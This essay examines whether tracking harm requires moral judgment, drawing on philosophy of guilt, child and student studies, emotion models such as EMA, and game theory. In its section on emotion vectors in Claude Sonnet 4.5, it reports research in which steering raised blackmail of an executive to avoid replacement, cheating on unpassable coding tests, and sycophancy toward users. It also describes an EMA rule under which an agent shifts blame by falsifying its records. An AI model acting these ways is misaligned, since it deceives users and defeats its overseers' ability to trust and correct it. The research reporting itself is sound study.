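A designer can specify doing nothing or following the usual procedure as a baseline without deciding what anyone is owed. A system can also apply a baseline, like a scale of severity, without sharing the moral view behind it. In one example, a healthy man named Billy walks past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. Maximising expected utility seems to favour killing him to save them. Beckers and colleagues instead use everyone's current health as the baseline, so taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. A program could reach this result without a rule against killing. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, and a designer who thought the patients were entitled to a cure might choose a different one.

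Expected harm leaves out some things people care about. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury. People tend to find the first more troubling. A system that treated the two policies differently would be responding to something besides expected harm, possibly to fairness.

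### Expected, foreseen and actual harm

Suppose the agent consults an old log and concludes that there is only a 0.1% chance that anybody needs the folder. The current records, which it didn't open, support a figure of 1%. It deletes the folder, and the next day a colleague needs it. Leaving aside the risk to the server, and taking an intact folder as the baseline, the harm comes to three different amounts:

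| Kind of harm | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by the agent | 0.1% × 100 | 0.1 |
| Expected on the available evidence | 1% × 100 | 1 |
| Actual | The colleague needs the folder | 100 |

All three kinds of harm affect blame. In the shooting cases that Malle and colleagues review, liability was higher when the victim died than when the shot missed, although the shooter's intention was the same. The other two kinds matter because blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known. An agent that didn't check the current records seems careless even if nobody ever needs the folder.

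Actual harm is a poor guide to blame when nobody could have predicted it. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to a patient who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed the patient, but did so by accident, and prescribing the drug was the morally preferable choice.

An agent deciding what to do can consider only the harm it foresees, so a researcher testing whether it tracks expected harm should vary the evidence the agent reads. Varying only the eventual outcome would instead show how people judge the agent afterwards.

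### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

People often feel afraid of a danger before they estimate any probabilities. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for something comparable inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "calm" and "guilty". For each word and each of 100 topics, the model wrote 12 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and circumstances.

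The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed from the result the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. This left a direction in the model's activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They mostly used vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

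The vectors responded to emotional content in documents unrelated to the stories. The "guilty" vector made the model more likely to produce "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". In its test prompt, a user had forgotten their mother's birthday and was at a party instead of calling her. A vector so closely linked to blame is a poor candidate for a state without moral content, and the prompt describes the user's guilt rather than the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues discuss steering results in detail only for other emotions.

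#### The dose test

To check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one example, a user reports taking a certain amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The researchers measured the vectors just before the model answered. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study.

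In another version, the user is delighted that the pain has gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. The researchers compared a safe dose of 1,000 milligrams with a life-threatening one of 8,000. At the number, the early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses. In later layers, where the model had combined the number with the surrounding words, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even while the model was still processing the user's cheerful message. The vector therefore seems to reflect an assessment of the situation rather than the user's expressed mood.

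#### Steering with the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They first asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also tended to shift them most when added ($r = 0.85$).

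In a more elaborate test, the model played an email assistant that learns that another AI system is about to replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In one version of the scenario, steering at 5% of the typical size of the model's activity had large effects:

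| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects at the same strength, so general disruption of the model can't explain the results. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't simply depend on whether the mood was good or bad. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but with a larger amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

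The results for "nervous" are the most relevant to moral judgment. Reducing this vector increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations in its reasoning. Without steering, it usually voiced some ethical concern even when it then committed blackmail. Its explicit moral reasoning therefore seems to depend partly on a state that is not itself a moral judgment. The "nervous" vector may also represent some disapproval, because people in stories are often nervous about doing something wrong.

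The researchers found similar effects on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one case, the model cheated under "desperate" steering while its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the output would have missed the state that made cheating more likely.

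Steering the model toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more likely to go along with users' implausible claims, and steering it away from them made it harsher. When steered toward "loving", it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, it politely suggested that the matches were coincidences.

#### No lasting record of one character's state

The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. While the model reads a user's message, they tend to reflect the user's emotion, and just before it answers, they reflect the emotion of the coming response. Their values just before the response correlated more strongly with their values during it ($r = 0.87$) than their values at the end of the user's message did ($r = 0.59$). The same vectors also represented the emotions of fictional characters.

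Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion inside a language model by training a probe on conversations in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention what they felt. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training conversations. The model may not need a lasting record, since it can work out the relevant emotion again from earlier text.

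If the agent with the full disk worked the same way, its "afraid" vector might rise while it read that a folder was irreplaceable and fall when it moved on to the next file. Any later caution would depend on the agent drawing on the earlier passage when it came to delete something. An agent could track expected harm without a lasting mood, but a researcher should measure its internal activity when it decides what to do as well as when it first reads about the danger.

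#### Fear and the size of a harm

The dose test is useful evidence about severity because it contains no moral question. The user asks for practical help without using words such as "wrong", and the person in danger is the one who took the pills. In another of the study's examples, the "angry" vector rose when a user wanted to keep young, low-income people spending on a game with gambling-like features. That request involves both harm and exploitation, so the example can't show whether the vector responds to harm or to wrongdoing. The researchers derived the emotion vectors from stories about feelings, unlike the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal that have been found in some models.

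The dose test leaves a gap in the case for tracking. The steering experiments used other tasks, so they don't show that the model's response to the dose affects its advice. A researcher could test this by subtracting the "afraid" vector while the model answers the user who took 8,000 milligrams and checking whether it still urges them to get help.

The other gap is between fear of an outcome and its expected harm, which is its probability times its severity. A larger dose makes injury both more likely and more serious, so the test can't show whether the vector follows probability or severity. Human fear often doesn't match expected harm, and the model learned its emotion concepts largely from human writing. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which significantly increased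 the number of deaths. People also routinely ignore the small risk of a fatal crash when they drive at the speed limit.

A better test would vary probability and severity while holding expected harm constant. An agent could read that one action has a 1% chance of destroying 100 hours of work and another has a 50% chance of destroying 2 hours. The expected loss is 1 hour in both cases, so a state that tracked expected harm should be about equally strong for both actions, whereas one that tracked severity should be stronger for the first.

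The researcher would also have to vary how much harm would occur without the model's action. The user who has taken too much Tylenol is in danger before the model replies, so the vector may respond to danger in general rather than to the harm the model's own action would add. To separate these, the researcher could have the agent consider deleting a folder that a failing disk is about to destroy anyway, and then an identical folder on a healthy disk. The same work is at risk in both cases, but deleting the folder would make someone worse off only if the disk is healthy.

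## Guilt without a judgment of wrongdoing in people and animals

Unlike fear, which usually concerns a harm that may still happen, guilt usually concerns one that already has. Philosophers tie guilt more closely to moral judgment than they do almost any other emotion. If people can feel guilty about a harm they caused without judging that they did wrong, a response to causation and harm can shape behaviour even where a moral judgment seems most likely to be involved, without one being made.

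### The received account of guilt

Most philosophers who discuss guilt assume that feeling guilty includes the thought of having done something morally wrong. In *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, Michael Zhao calls this the received account and finds versions of it in John Rawls, Martha Nussbaum and several others.

On the received account, guilt involves the thought that one has done something wrong, but one doesn't have to believe that thought. Zhao describes someone who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish household and no longer believes that eating pork is wrong, but who may still feel guilty when ordering a Cuban sandwich. On this account, eating the sandwich still *seems* wrong to them, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Philosophers call this kind of seeming a construal.

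Even on the standard account, a person can feel guilty without explicitly judging that they did wrong, because guilt involves a construal, which falls short of an explicit judgment. Their guilt still has moral content, since they must at least have an impression of having done wrong.

### A driver who was not at fault

Zhao's main counterexample is a real case. At eighteen, Darin Strauss killed a classmate whose bicycle swerved across two lanes of traffic in front of his car. The police found that he had been driving at a safe speed and probably could not have stopped in time. He felt guilty for decades. According to Zhao, Strauss did not blame himself but felt guilty that someone was dead because he had driven down a certain road.

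Two further cases involve people who did even less. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, told a friend he thought he had caused the death by absorbing more than his share of nutrients in the womb. A man whose car overturned on an icy bridge felt guilty after a firefighter fell to his death while trying to reach him. Zhao argues that none of the three met the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are acting freely and being able to foresee the outcome. But each believed the death would not have happened without him, which is the but-for test.

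That test picks out too many people to be the whole explanation. A manager who assigns a lorry driver to a route is also a but-for cause of any death the driver causes on it. Zhao suggests that the manager may feel little guilt because the connection is weak and indirect. If so, guilt varies with something like causal directness, though Zhao has no measurements to support this.

On Zhao's own account, a person who feels guilty represents part of the self as implicated in something bad. A part of the self is any feature central to how the person thinks of themselves. Someone who identifies only with their will, meaning what they intend, will feel guilty only about bad intentions and carelessness. Someone who also identifies with their actions can feel guilty about an accident, as Strauss did. Someone who identifies with everything that happens because of them can feel guilty about the firefighter.

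The strength of the guilt depends on how much the person identifies with the feature, how far that feature is implicated in the outcome, and how bad the outcome is. The last two correspond roughly to causal directness and actual harm. Expected harm is not a factor, which fits Strauss's case because driving at a safe speed carries very little expected harm.

On Zhao's account, guilt doesn't require judging that an action was wrong, but it still involves a moral evaluation of the outcome as bad, meaning that people have a *moral* reason not to bring it about. Regret doesn't require this evaluation, so someone who gave up on a dream may regret it deeply without feeling guilty. If Zhao is right, a system that only estimated how many hours of work a deletion would destroy would lack the moral evaluation that human guilt includes.

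### Hidden blame, or a different emotion?

A defender of the received account could say that the driver did do wrong. Sliwa, whom Zhao quotes, argues that people have an obligation not to kill, not merely to avoid killing carelessly. Zhao answers that this conflicts with the idea of guilt as self-punishment, since nobody should punish a blameless driver. This defense also can't explain the other two cases, because neither Presley nor the man in the wreck was doing anything at the time. However, the evidence about Presley is thin. It comes from a private conversation, and he may have seen his supposed greed in the womb as sinful.

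Another defence is that people like Strauss do blame themselves at some level. *The Emotion of Guilt* (Meriste, 2025) discusses the philosopher John Deigh's version, in which part of a person's mind believes they are guilty although the person as a whole does not. Meriste accepts that people hold contradictory beliefs. But no evidence could refute a theory that assumes a hidden belief whenever someone feels guilty, whatever that person reports.

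Zhao argues instead that feelings persist despite contrary beliefs when the mind relies on an assumption that is usually correct. For example, violent motion often means danger, so turbulence frightens passengers who know they are safe. The assumption "if I caused it, I am to blame" is often false, so Zhao thinks the mind is unlikely to rely on it. Zhao weakens this argument in a footnote by conceding that people flinch at harmless snake-like objects because missing a real snake would be so dangerous. Failing to feel guilty about a real wrong can lose someone a friend, so an oversensitive assumption about blame might survive for the same reason.

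Other philosophers accept that Strauss didn't blame himself but deny that he felt guilt. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, holds that faultless harm calls for "agent-regret", Bernard Williams's term for regretting what one has done. Deigh prefers "remorse". "Sorrow" doesn't fully describe the feeling, because a passer-by can feel sorrow too, and drivers in these cases often want to do something for the victim's family. Zhao argues that the separate name "agent-regret" is artificial because the feeling is the same as guilt and produces the same wish to make amends. Meriste adds that people in these situations usually call their feeling "guilt".

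Calling the driver's state agent-regret rather than guilt makes little difference to whether people can track a harm they caused without judging that they did wrong. Anyone who calls it agent-regret already accepts that pain at having caused harm can lead people to try to repair it, without any thought of having done wrong. Only those who attribute hidden self-blame to the driver deny this.

Another objection is that harm to others is already a moral matter, so a response to it can't be morally neutral. Meriste defends a moralised view of harm and ties guilt to moral *badness* rather than moral wrongness, which is close to Zhao's position. The objection may well hold for guilt, but it doesn't follow that every estimate of harm is moral, as the example of frost damaging a crop showed.

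### Guilt in response to someone else's blame

Psychologists often explain guilt in terms of self-blame rather than a judgment of wrongdoing. In Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus's model, people feel guilty when an event matters to them, goes against what they want, and is something they hold themselves accountable for. In *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, Parkinson and Illingworth examined whether people can feel guilty without holding themselves accountable.

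In their first study, 30 students kept a diary for two weeks and recorded every occasion on which someone close to them blamed them. They rated guilt, self-blame and five other emotions from 1 to 9. Twenty-five students recorded both reasonable and unreasonable blame, and Parkinson and Illingworth compared the first incident of each kind:

| | Reasonable blame | Unreasonable blame |
|---|---|---|
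| Average self-blame | 6.58 | 3.13 |
| Average guilt | 5.64 | 3.44 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Guilt after unreasonable blame was low on average, but six of the 25 students rated it above the midpoint. One rated guilt 7 and self-blame 1 after hearing that someone might not permit their plans for a social event.

In the second study, 14 students recalled an incident in which someone close to them blamed them for something that wasn't their fault, and another in which the other person knew the student was not responsible. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 3.79 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. In the first case, guilt correlated strongly with wanting to make amends ($r = 0.76$) and hardly at all with feeling accountable ($r = 0.14$). The wish to make amends could as easily result from guilt as cause it.

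In the third study, 22 students recalled four incidents, one for each combination of self-blame (present or absent) and someone else's blame (present or absent). Self-blame had by far the larger effect. Average guilt was 6.33 with it and 1.17 without it. Another person's blame increased guilt only when the students did not blame themselves.

The weak correlations are poor evidence that self-blame didn't matter. With so few students, a correlation of 0.11 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Parkinson and Illingworth also acknowledge that their questionnaires could have missed unconscious self-blame, or self-blame about something else, such as failing to protect a friend. The individual reports of strong guilt with almost no self-blame are more persuasive, because a few good examples are enough to show that this sometimes happens.

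These students seem to have been responding to someone else's verdict. In the second study, the more a student's guilt differed between the two incidents, the more the blame they expected from the other person tended to differ too ($r = 0.74$). Their guilt may therefore have tracked the accusation more closely than any harm they had caused.

### Causing a mishap and watching one

Young children are a useful comparison because they have had less time to learn moral rules. *The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (Vaish, 2018) describes guilt as sympathy for a victim combined with awareness of having caused the harm. Either one alone could lead a child to try to repair the harm, so an experiment has to vary them separately.

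*The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2016) reports a study of 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. The Atlantic's *When Guilt Is Good* describes the procedure. Children played with a marble track beside a block tower that an experimenter claimed to have built with great care. She asked them not to damage it and turned her back, and after a few runs a marble knocked part of the tower down. The study varied whether the child or an adult seemed to have caused the mishap, and whether it harmed someone.

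Three-year-olds did the most to repair damage when they had both caused it and harmed someone by it, whereas two-year-olds did more whenever someone was harmed, regardless of who caused it. Vaish reports in *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood* that where the two-year-olds looked depended on both who had caused the mishap and whether it was harmful. They apparently had information about their own causal role but did not use it when deciding whether to help. The three-year-olds did use it, although they may also have been responding to having ignored the experimenter's request.

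Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children’s Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, looked for a response that might not show up in behaviour. Pupils widen with emotional arousal, so the researchers measured how much children's pupil size changed from the start to the end of each trial. They tested 64 children at each age. The child or an adult started a toy train carrying coloured water to another adult, but the experimenters had altered the track so that the train fell over and spilled the water. The child then either handed the victim a paper towel or reached for it just as someone else took it and handed it over.

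| Who started the train | Who handed over the towel | Pupil change at age 3 | Pupil change at age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 0.9% | 2% |
| Child | Someone else | 7% | 7% |
| Adult | Child | 2% | 3% |
| Adult | Someone else | 3% | 3% |

Who handed over the towel mattered much more to children who had caused the spill by starting the train than to those who had only watched it. This pattern was barely statistically significant in three-year-olds ($p = 0.04$) and fell just short of significance in two-year-olds ($p = 0.058$). The difference between the age groups was not significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think the younger children lacked the response. Children who had caused the spill were no quicker to help than those who had watched, so measuring only how quickly they helped would not have revealed a difference.

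In every condition, the victim got a towel and wiped up the water, so the children's arousal did not depend simply on whether anyone had reversed the damage. Annoyance at losing the towel can't explain the result either, because children who had only watched the accident lost it in the same way. Hepach and colleagues conclude that children who cause harm want to repair it themselves, perhaps to restore their relationship with the victim. If so, the children were responding to whether they had made up with the victim.

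The experiment confounds causing the accident with being blamed for it. When the water spilled, the victim told whoever had started the train, "You hit the button too hard." Children who had caused the accident therefore heard the victim blame them, while the others heard the victim blame an adult. Given what Parkinson and Illingworth found in students, the accusation might account for some of the children's arousal.

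### Appraisal on several levels

In appraisal theories, emotions come from evaluating what an event means for one's goals or concerns. Some of these theories allow a person to evaluate the same event in several ways at once. The psychologists Howard Leventhal and Klaus Scherer proposed three levels in 1987:

| Level | How it works | Example after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Inborn reflexes | Flinching at the crash |
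| Schematic | Learned associations that act automatically | Feeling sick on seeing the victim, as after earlier accidents |
| Conceptual | Reasoning from memories, rules and expectations | Concluding that nobody could have stopped in time |

Each level can evaluate the same features of an event, such as whether it is pleasant or gets in the way of a goal. In Leventhal and Scherer's account, people assess whether an action fits social norms and their idea of themselves through moral evaluation at the conceptual level and through learned patterns about themselves and others at the schematic level. A person could therefore respond habitually to hurting people without reasoning about whether the action was wrong.

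Craig Smith later developed a related model with Leslie Kirby, in which perception, learned association and reasoning all supply information to what they call appraisal detectors. The detectors combine this information, and the result produces the emotion. Association is fast and can work with images and sensations. Reasoning is slower and more flexible but needs information in a form close to language.

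Either model can explain why a feeling doesn't follow a person's considered opinion. Strauss could have concluded that he wasn't at fault and still felt guilty because of an association between his own actions and someone's death. Such guilt should start before any reasoning about fault, persist after a convincing argument that the person wasn't at fault, and weaken gradually through new experiences. Zhao also discusses a driver who killed a motorcyclist and grew impatient with friends who told her that it wasn't her fault. Her impatience fits the prediction, but it also fits Zhao's view that her guilt was never about fault.

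It is still unclear what the lower levels register. A child whose parents scold them for every breakage may learn to connect causing damage with disapproval. The child's later guilt over an accident would then contain something like a verdict, as in the case of the Cuban sandwich. Another child might learn only that other people's pain is unpleasant. Telling these two cases apart would require different experiments, and a theory with several levels can explain almost any mismatch between belief and feeling unless researchers measure the levels independently.

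### Does guilt require the concept of guilt?

Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion suggests that feeling guilt requires much more. *Emotionless Animals* (Birch, 2024) explains the theory using fear. On this theory, someone with a racing heart who sees a bear approaching feels afraid only if they interpret these things using the concept of fear, so anyone without the concept cannot have the emotion.

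Barrett regards emotion concepts such as fear as highly abstract. People can fear a bear, a cue to walk on stage or an email about a job application. These have almost nothing in common that the senses could detect, but people connect them through a socially learned idea of threat and of how it is appropriate to respond. Language helps people learn this idea, much as it helps them learn what counts as money. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to guilt, which people can feel after breaking a toy, forgetting a birthday or surviving a plane crash. On this theory, nobody could feel guilt without some grasp of social norms.

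That is a serious objection to attributing guilt to creatures without such concepts, but it doesn't show that the received account is right, because having the concept of guilt is different from judging that one has done wrong on a particular occasion. Strauss could have interpreted his distress as guilt because he knew that people feel this way after killing someone, while believing that he had done nothing wrong.

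Barrett doubts that any other species can form concepts this abstract, which under the theory would mean that animals have no emotions of their own. Barrett softens this by saying that a mouse frozen in front of a threat is afraid from the point of view of a human observer. Birch finds this unsatisfactory. If a scientist watched a film of the mouse years later, the mouse would then have been afraid from that scientist's point of view, even though nothing about its own experience would have changed.

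Birch suggests changing the theory so that emotion concepts work more like smell concepts. The concept "citrus" affects how people experience an odour, but it also picks out real similarities between odours. Animals could likewise learn to recognise similarities among their own bodily states. They would form categories useful to them, so a dog might have no category that matches human guilt. The main rival to Barrett's theory also gives little direct support for guilt in animals. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp listed seven basic emotions that he thought all mammals share, including fear, rage and care, but not guilt.

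An animal may not need an emotion to track harm. Birch points out that, even if Barrett is right, animals can have experiences that simply feel bad. The monkeys that Rowlands and Monsó discuss might have had such experiences without guilt or any judgment about themselves. To find something closer to guilt, researchers would have to compare animals that caused another's pain with animals that only watched it, as they did in the experiments with children.

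### What carries over to machines

The human cases are good evidence that someone can respond to having caused harm, and want to repair it, without an explicit judgment of wrongdoing, but much weaker evidence that a mind could do this without moral concepts. Strauss and the students had such concepts, and the three-year-olds may have had simple versions of them. Hepach and colleagues cite earlier work in which children that age shared less with an adult who had harmed someone.

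Researchers could fairly easily adapt the experiments with children to test an AI agent. Either the agent's own script or another program would delete a colleague's folder, which would be either essential or a spare copy. If the agent offered to restore the folder before anyone complained, and did so more often when its own script had deleted something essential, it would be behaving like the three-year-olds. In another version, the colleague could wrongly accuse the agent of another program's deletion. If the agent then apologised and tried just as hard to make amends, it would probably be responding to blame.

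Even a clear result would not establish that the agent felt guilt, because guilt may require things that tracking blame-relevant features does not. Zhao's account requires a self that the person identifies with, and it is unclear what, if anything, an AI agent identifies with. Barrett's theory requires bodily signals to interpret.

The biggest difference between people and language models is how strongly a report of guilt counts as evidence of guilt. Philosophers take Strauss's guilt seriously largely because he described it, and Parkinson and Illingworth relied entirely on what students wrote about themselves. A language model that writes "I feel terrible about this" after deleting a folder may only be repeating what people usually write in that situation.

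## Computational models of appraisal and guilt

Computer scientists have written programs that simulate human emotions, including guilt, and game theorists have written much simpler ones to find out when guilt is advantageous. Anyone can read the rules of these hand-written programs and check whether they include a moral judgment, whereas nobody can check every step that leads a person to feel guilty.

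### How EMA turns events into emotions

EMA, short for "EMotion and Adaptation", simulates how a character's emotions change as events unfold. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, base it on Smith and Lazarus's appraisal theory. The program keeps a record of what has happened, what is true now and what may happen next. The record includes what each agent intends, how probable each event is, and each state's utility, meaning how much an agent wants or dreads it. Planning software updates the record, and a separate set of rules works out several variables for every state that matters to someone:

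| Variable | What the rules work out |
|---|---|
| Desirability | How good or bad the state is for a given agent |
| Likelihood | How probable the state is |
| Causal attribution | Which agent brought it about |
| Controllability | Whether the character could change it |
| Changeability | Whether some other agent or event could change it |

Other rules attach emotion labels to patterns of these variables. A state that is bad for the character gets the label "fear" if it is uncertain and "sadness" if it is certain. If another agent caused it and the character has some control over it, the label is "anger". The label "guilt" requires only that the state is bad for someone else and that the character caused it.

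The variables also determine how the character copes. After harming someone, it prefers to make amends if controllability is medium or high, and to shift responsibility to another agent if controllability is low. If the character has limited control but something else may well change the situation, it prefers to wait.

The emotion labels play little role in EMA. Marsella and Gratch call them "primarily a convenience", useful for things like choosing a facial expression. Their main example unintentionally shows this. A pigeon flew into a room where they were filming actors, and within 2.6 seconds one actor looked startled, backed away, raised an umbrella against the bird and then moved to help it. Marsella and Gratch wrote a model of the scene and ran EMA on it. The program produced surprise, then fear while the bird was too close to hit, then anger once the actor had room to swing the umbrella.

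When the bird got caught in another actor's hair, EMA produced "anger" again, although the actor in the video seemed concerned for the bird. EMA still chose the right action, to help, because it was enough that the bird's injury was undesirable and the character could do something about it. Similarly, a programmer could delete the word "guilt" from EMA and the character would still make amends.

Marsella and Gratch also use the example to argue against theories with several levels of appraisal. In EMA, appraisal is always fast and automatic, and emotions develop slowly only when the character needs time to work out what is going on.

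### Running the disk-space example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a colleague needs the folder. Losing it would have a utility of −100 for her, and waiting for someone to restore it from the archive would have a utility of −2. Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, give the formulas for an earlier version of EMA. The probability that a planned action will have a certain effect is

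$$P(\text{effect}) = P_{EX} \times P(\text{intend}) \times \prod P(\text{precondition}),$$

where $P_{EX}$ is the probability of the effect if the agent carries out the action. If the agent firmly intends to delete the folder and nothing stands in the way, the probability of a harmful loss is 1% × 1 × 1 = 1%. The script has an engineer's approval as a precondition, so if she approves half of all scripts, the probability falls to 0.5%.

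EMA bases the intensity of an emotion on probability times utility. That gives 1 for deleting the folder, 0.5 for the script and 0.02 for the archive, the same as the expected harms calculated earlier.

Reparability enters through a separate number, the probability $P_{REP}$ that the agent can find another way to reach a goal if something defeats its current plan. The probability of reaching a threatened goal is

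$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{plan works})\,(1 - P(\text{threat})) + P_{REP}\,P(\text{threat}).$$

Suppose the goal is for the folder to stay available, which is certain unless somebody deletes it. If the agent is sure to delete it, the probability of reaching the goal is 0 without a backup and 0.95 with a backup that works 95% of the time. With the script and no backup, the probability is 0.5.

Now suppose that the agent has acted and the colleague does turn out to need the folder:

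| | Deleted without a backup | Moved to an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability for the colleague | −100 | −2 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 |
| Causal attribution | The agent | The agent |
| Controllability | Low | High |
| Emotion label | Guilt | Guilt, but much weaker |
| Preferred way of coping | Shift responsibility | Make amends by restoring the folder |

If a nightly recovery job might bring the deleted folder back, changeability would be high, and the agent would prefer to wait.

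To shift responsibility, the agent changes its record of who caused the loss. EMA allows this only if the other agent had some causal role, like the engineer who asked for more space. The rule may model people realistically, but it would be dangerous in a working AI agent because the agent would be most inclined to falsify its records when it had done permanent damage.

EMA handles causal directness crudely because it attributes an outcome to an agent without counting the steps between them. In the script example, the person modeling the situation has to enter the deletion as either the AI agent's action or the engineer's. If it is entered as the engineer's, the AI agent gets no guilt label.

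The earlier version would also produce no guilt over deleting a colleague's only backup. When it appraises a state from another agent's perspective, it counts only what that agent values for its own sake, and people value a backup as a means of recovering their data.

### Is there a verdict among the steps?

Descriptions of EMA use many moral words. Marsella and Gratch describe causal attribution as a matter of who deserves credit or blame, and making amends as redressing a wrong. One rule in the earlier version marks an agent as "blameworthy".

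That rule requires only that the event is undesirable and that the agent was responsible for its cause. It does not check whether the agent broke a norm, meant to do harm or had an excuse. A programmer could rename the mark "caused something unwanted" and the program would behave the same way. As with Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame", the mark's name is not evidence of a moral judgment.

In this simple form, EMA produces a guilt-like response without any judgment that someone did wrong. It would assign the label "guilt" to Darin Strauss, the driver who killed a cyclist through no fault of his own. It would still assign that label if he concluded that he was not at fault, because fault is not one of its variables, but not if he came to believe that someone else had caused the death. This is much as Zhao thinks guilt behaves, but it only weakly supports Zhao's theory, since a program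 can match a feeling's pattern without sharing its causes.

### Mao and Gratch's model of blame

Marsella and Gratch also allow causal attribution to take account of intention, foreknowledge and coercion. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) describes a program that does this, based on Shaver's and Weiner's theories of blame. The program uses cause and coercion to identify who is responsible, and intention and foreseeability to determine how responsible they are. It then assigns credit or blame.

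In one example, two riflemen shoot a prisoner on their captain's order. Both caused the death, but if the order left them no real choice, the program moves some or all of the responsibility to the captain. Mao and Gratch criticise Chockler and Halpern's measure for leaving out intention and freedom of choice.

The two programs can give different answers about the same deletion:

| What happens | Simple version of EMA | Mao and Gratch's model |
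|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the folder in order to hurt a colleague | The agent caused the harm | The agent deserves a lot of blame |
| The agent deletes it with no way of foreseeing the harm | The agent caused the harm | The agent deserves little or no blame |
| An administrator forces the agent to delete it | The agent caused the harm | The administrator deserves some or all of the blame |

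Mao and Gratch present their program as a model of how people judge blame, and their experiments found that it predicted those judgments. They also propose using its output to decide when a virtual character should feel anger or guilt, and which behaviour a learning system should reinforce. In a system that used the output in these ways, the assignment of blame would work as the system's own verdict, not only as a prediction of other people's.

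The program's inputs are answers to factual questions about whether someone caused, intended or foresaw a loss, or acted under threat. None of them is a moral judgment. The verdict comes from how the program combines these answers and what it does with the result. Finding that an AI agent represents cause and harm does not by itself show whether the agent also reaches a verdict, because EMA and Mao and Gratch's model both need this information.

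### Guilt as a cost in a repeated game

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when agents copy others who do well. Its models of guilt use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

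Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, represent guilt with a counter and a threshold. The counter goes up by 1 when the agent does something it considers wrong, which in this game means defecting. When the counter reaches the threshold, the agent's payoff falls by a guilt cost $\gamma$, and some agents also switch to cooperating. The partner gains nothing from this deduction, which only punishes the agent.

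They compared guilt that ignores the partner's behaviour with guilt that arises only if the partner cooperated or also paid for defecting. The difference is large for an agent that defects once, feels guilty and then cooperates. With a guilt cost of 4, the total scores over ten rounds are:

| | Guilt ignores the partner | Guilt depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-prone agent against a constant defector | −13 | 0 |
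| Constant defector against a guilt-prone agent | 18 | 0 |
| Each of two guilt-prone agents | 5 | 5 |

When guilt ignores the partner, constant defectors exploit the guilt-prone agents and take over the population. When it depends on the partner, guilt-prone agents that change their behaviour can beat every kind of defector, provided that

$$\frac{T + P - R - S}{2} < \gamma < (\Omega - 1)(R - P).$$

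Here $T$ is the score for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector, and $\Omega$ is the number of rounds. With the scores above, $\gamma$ must lie between 1 and 9. If $\gamma$ is lower, agents that feel guilty but keep defecting score higher than those that reform. If it is higher, nine rounds of cooperation do not make up for the points initially deducted for guilt.

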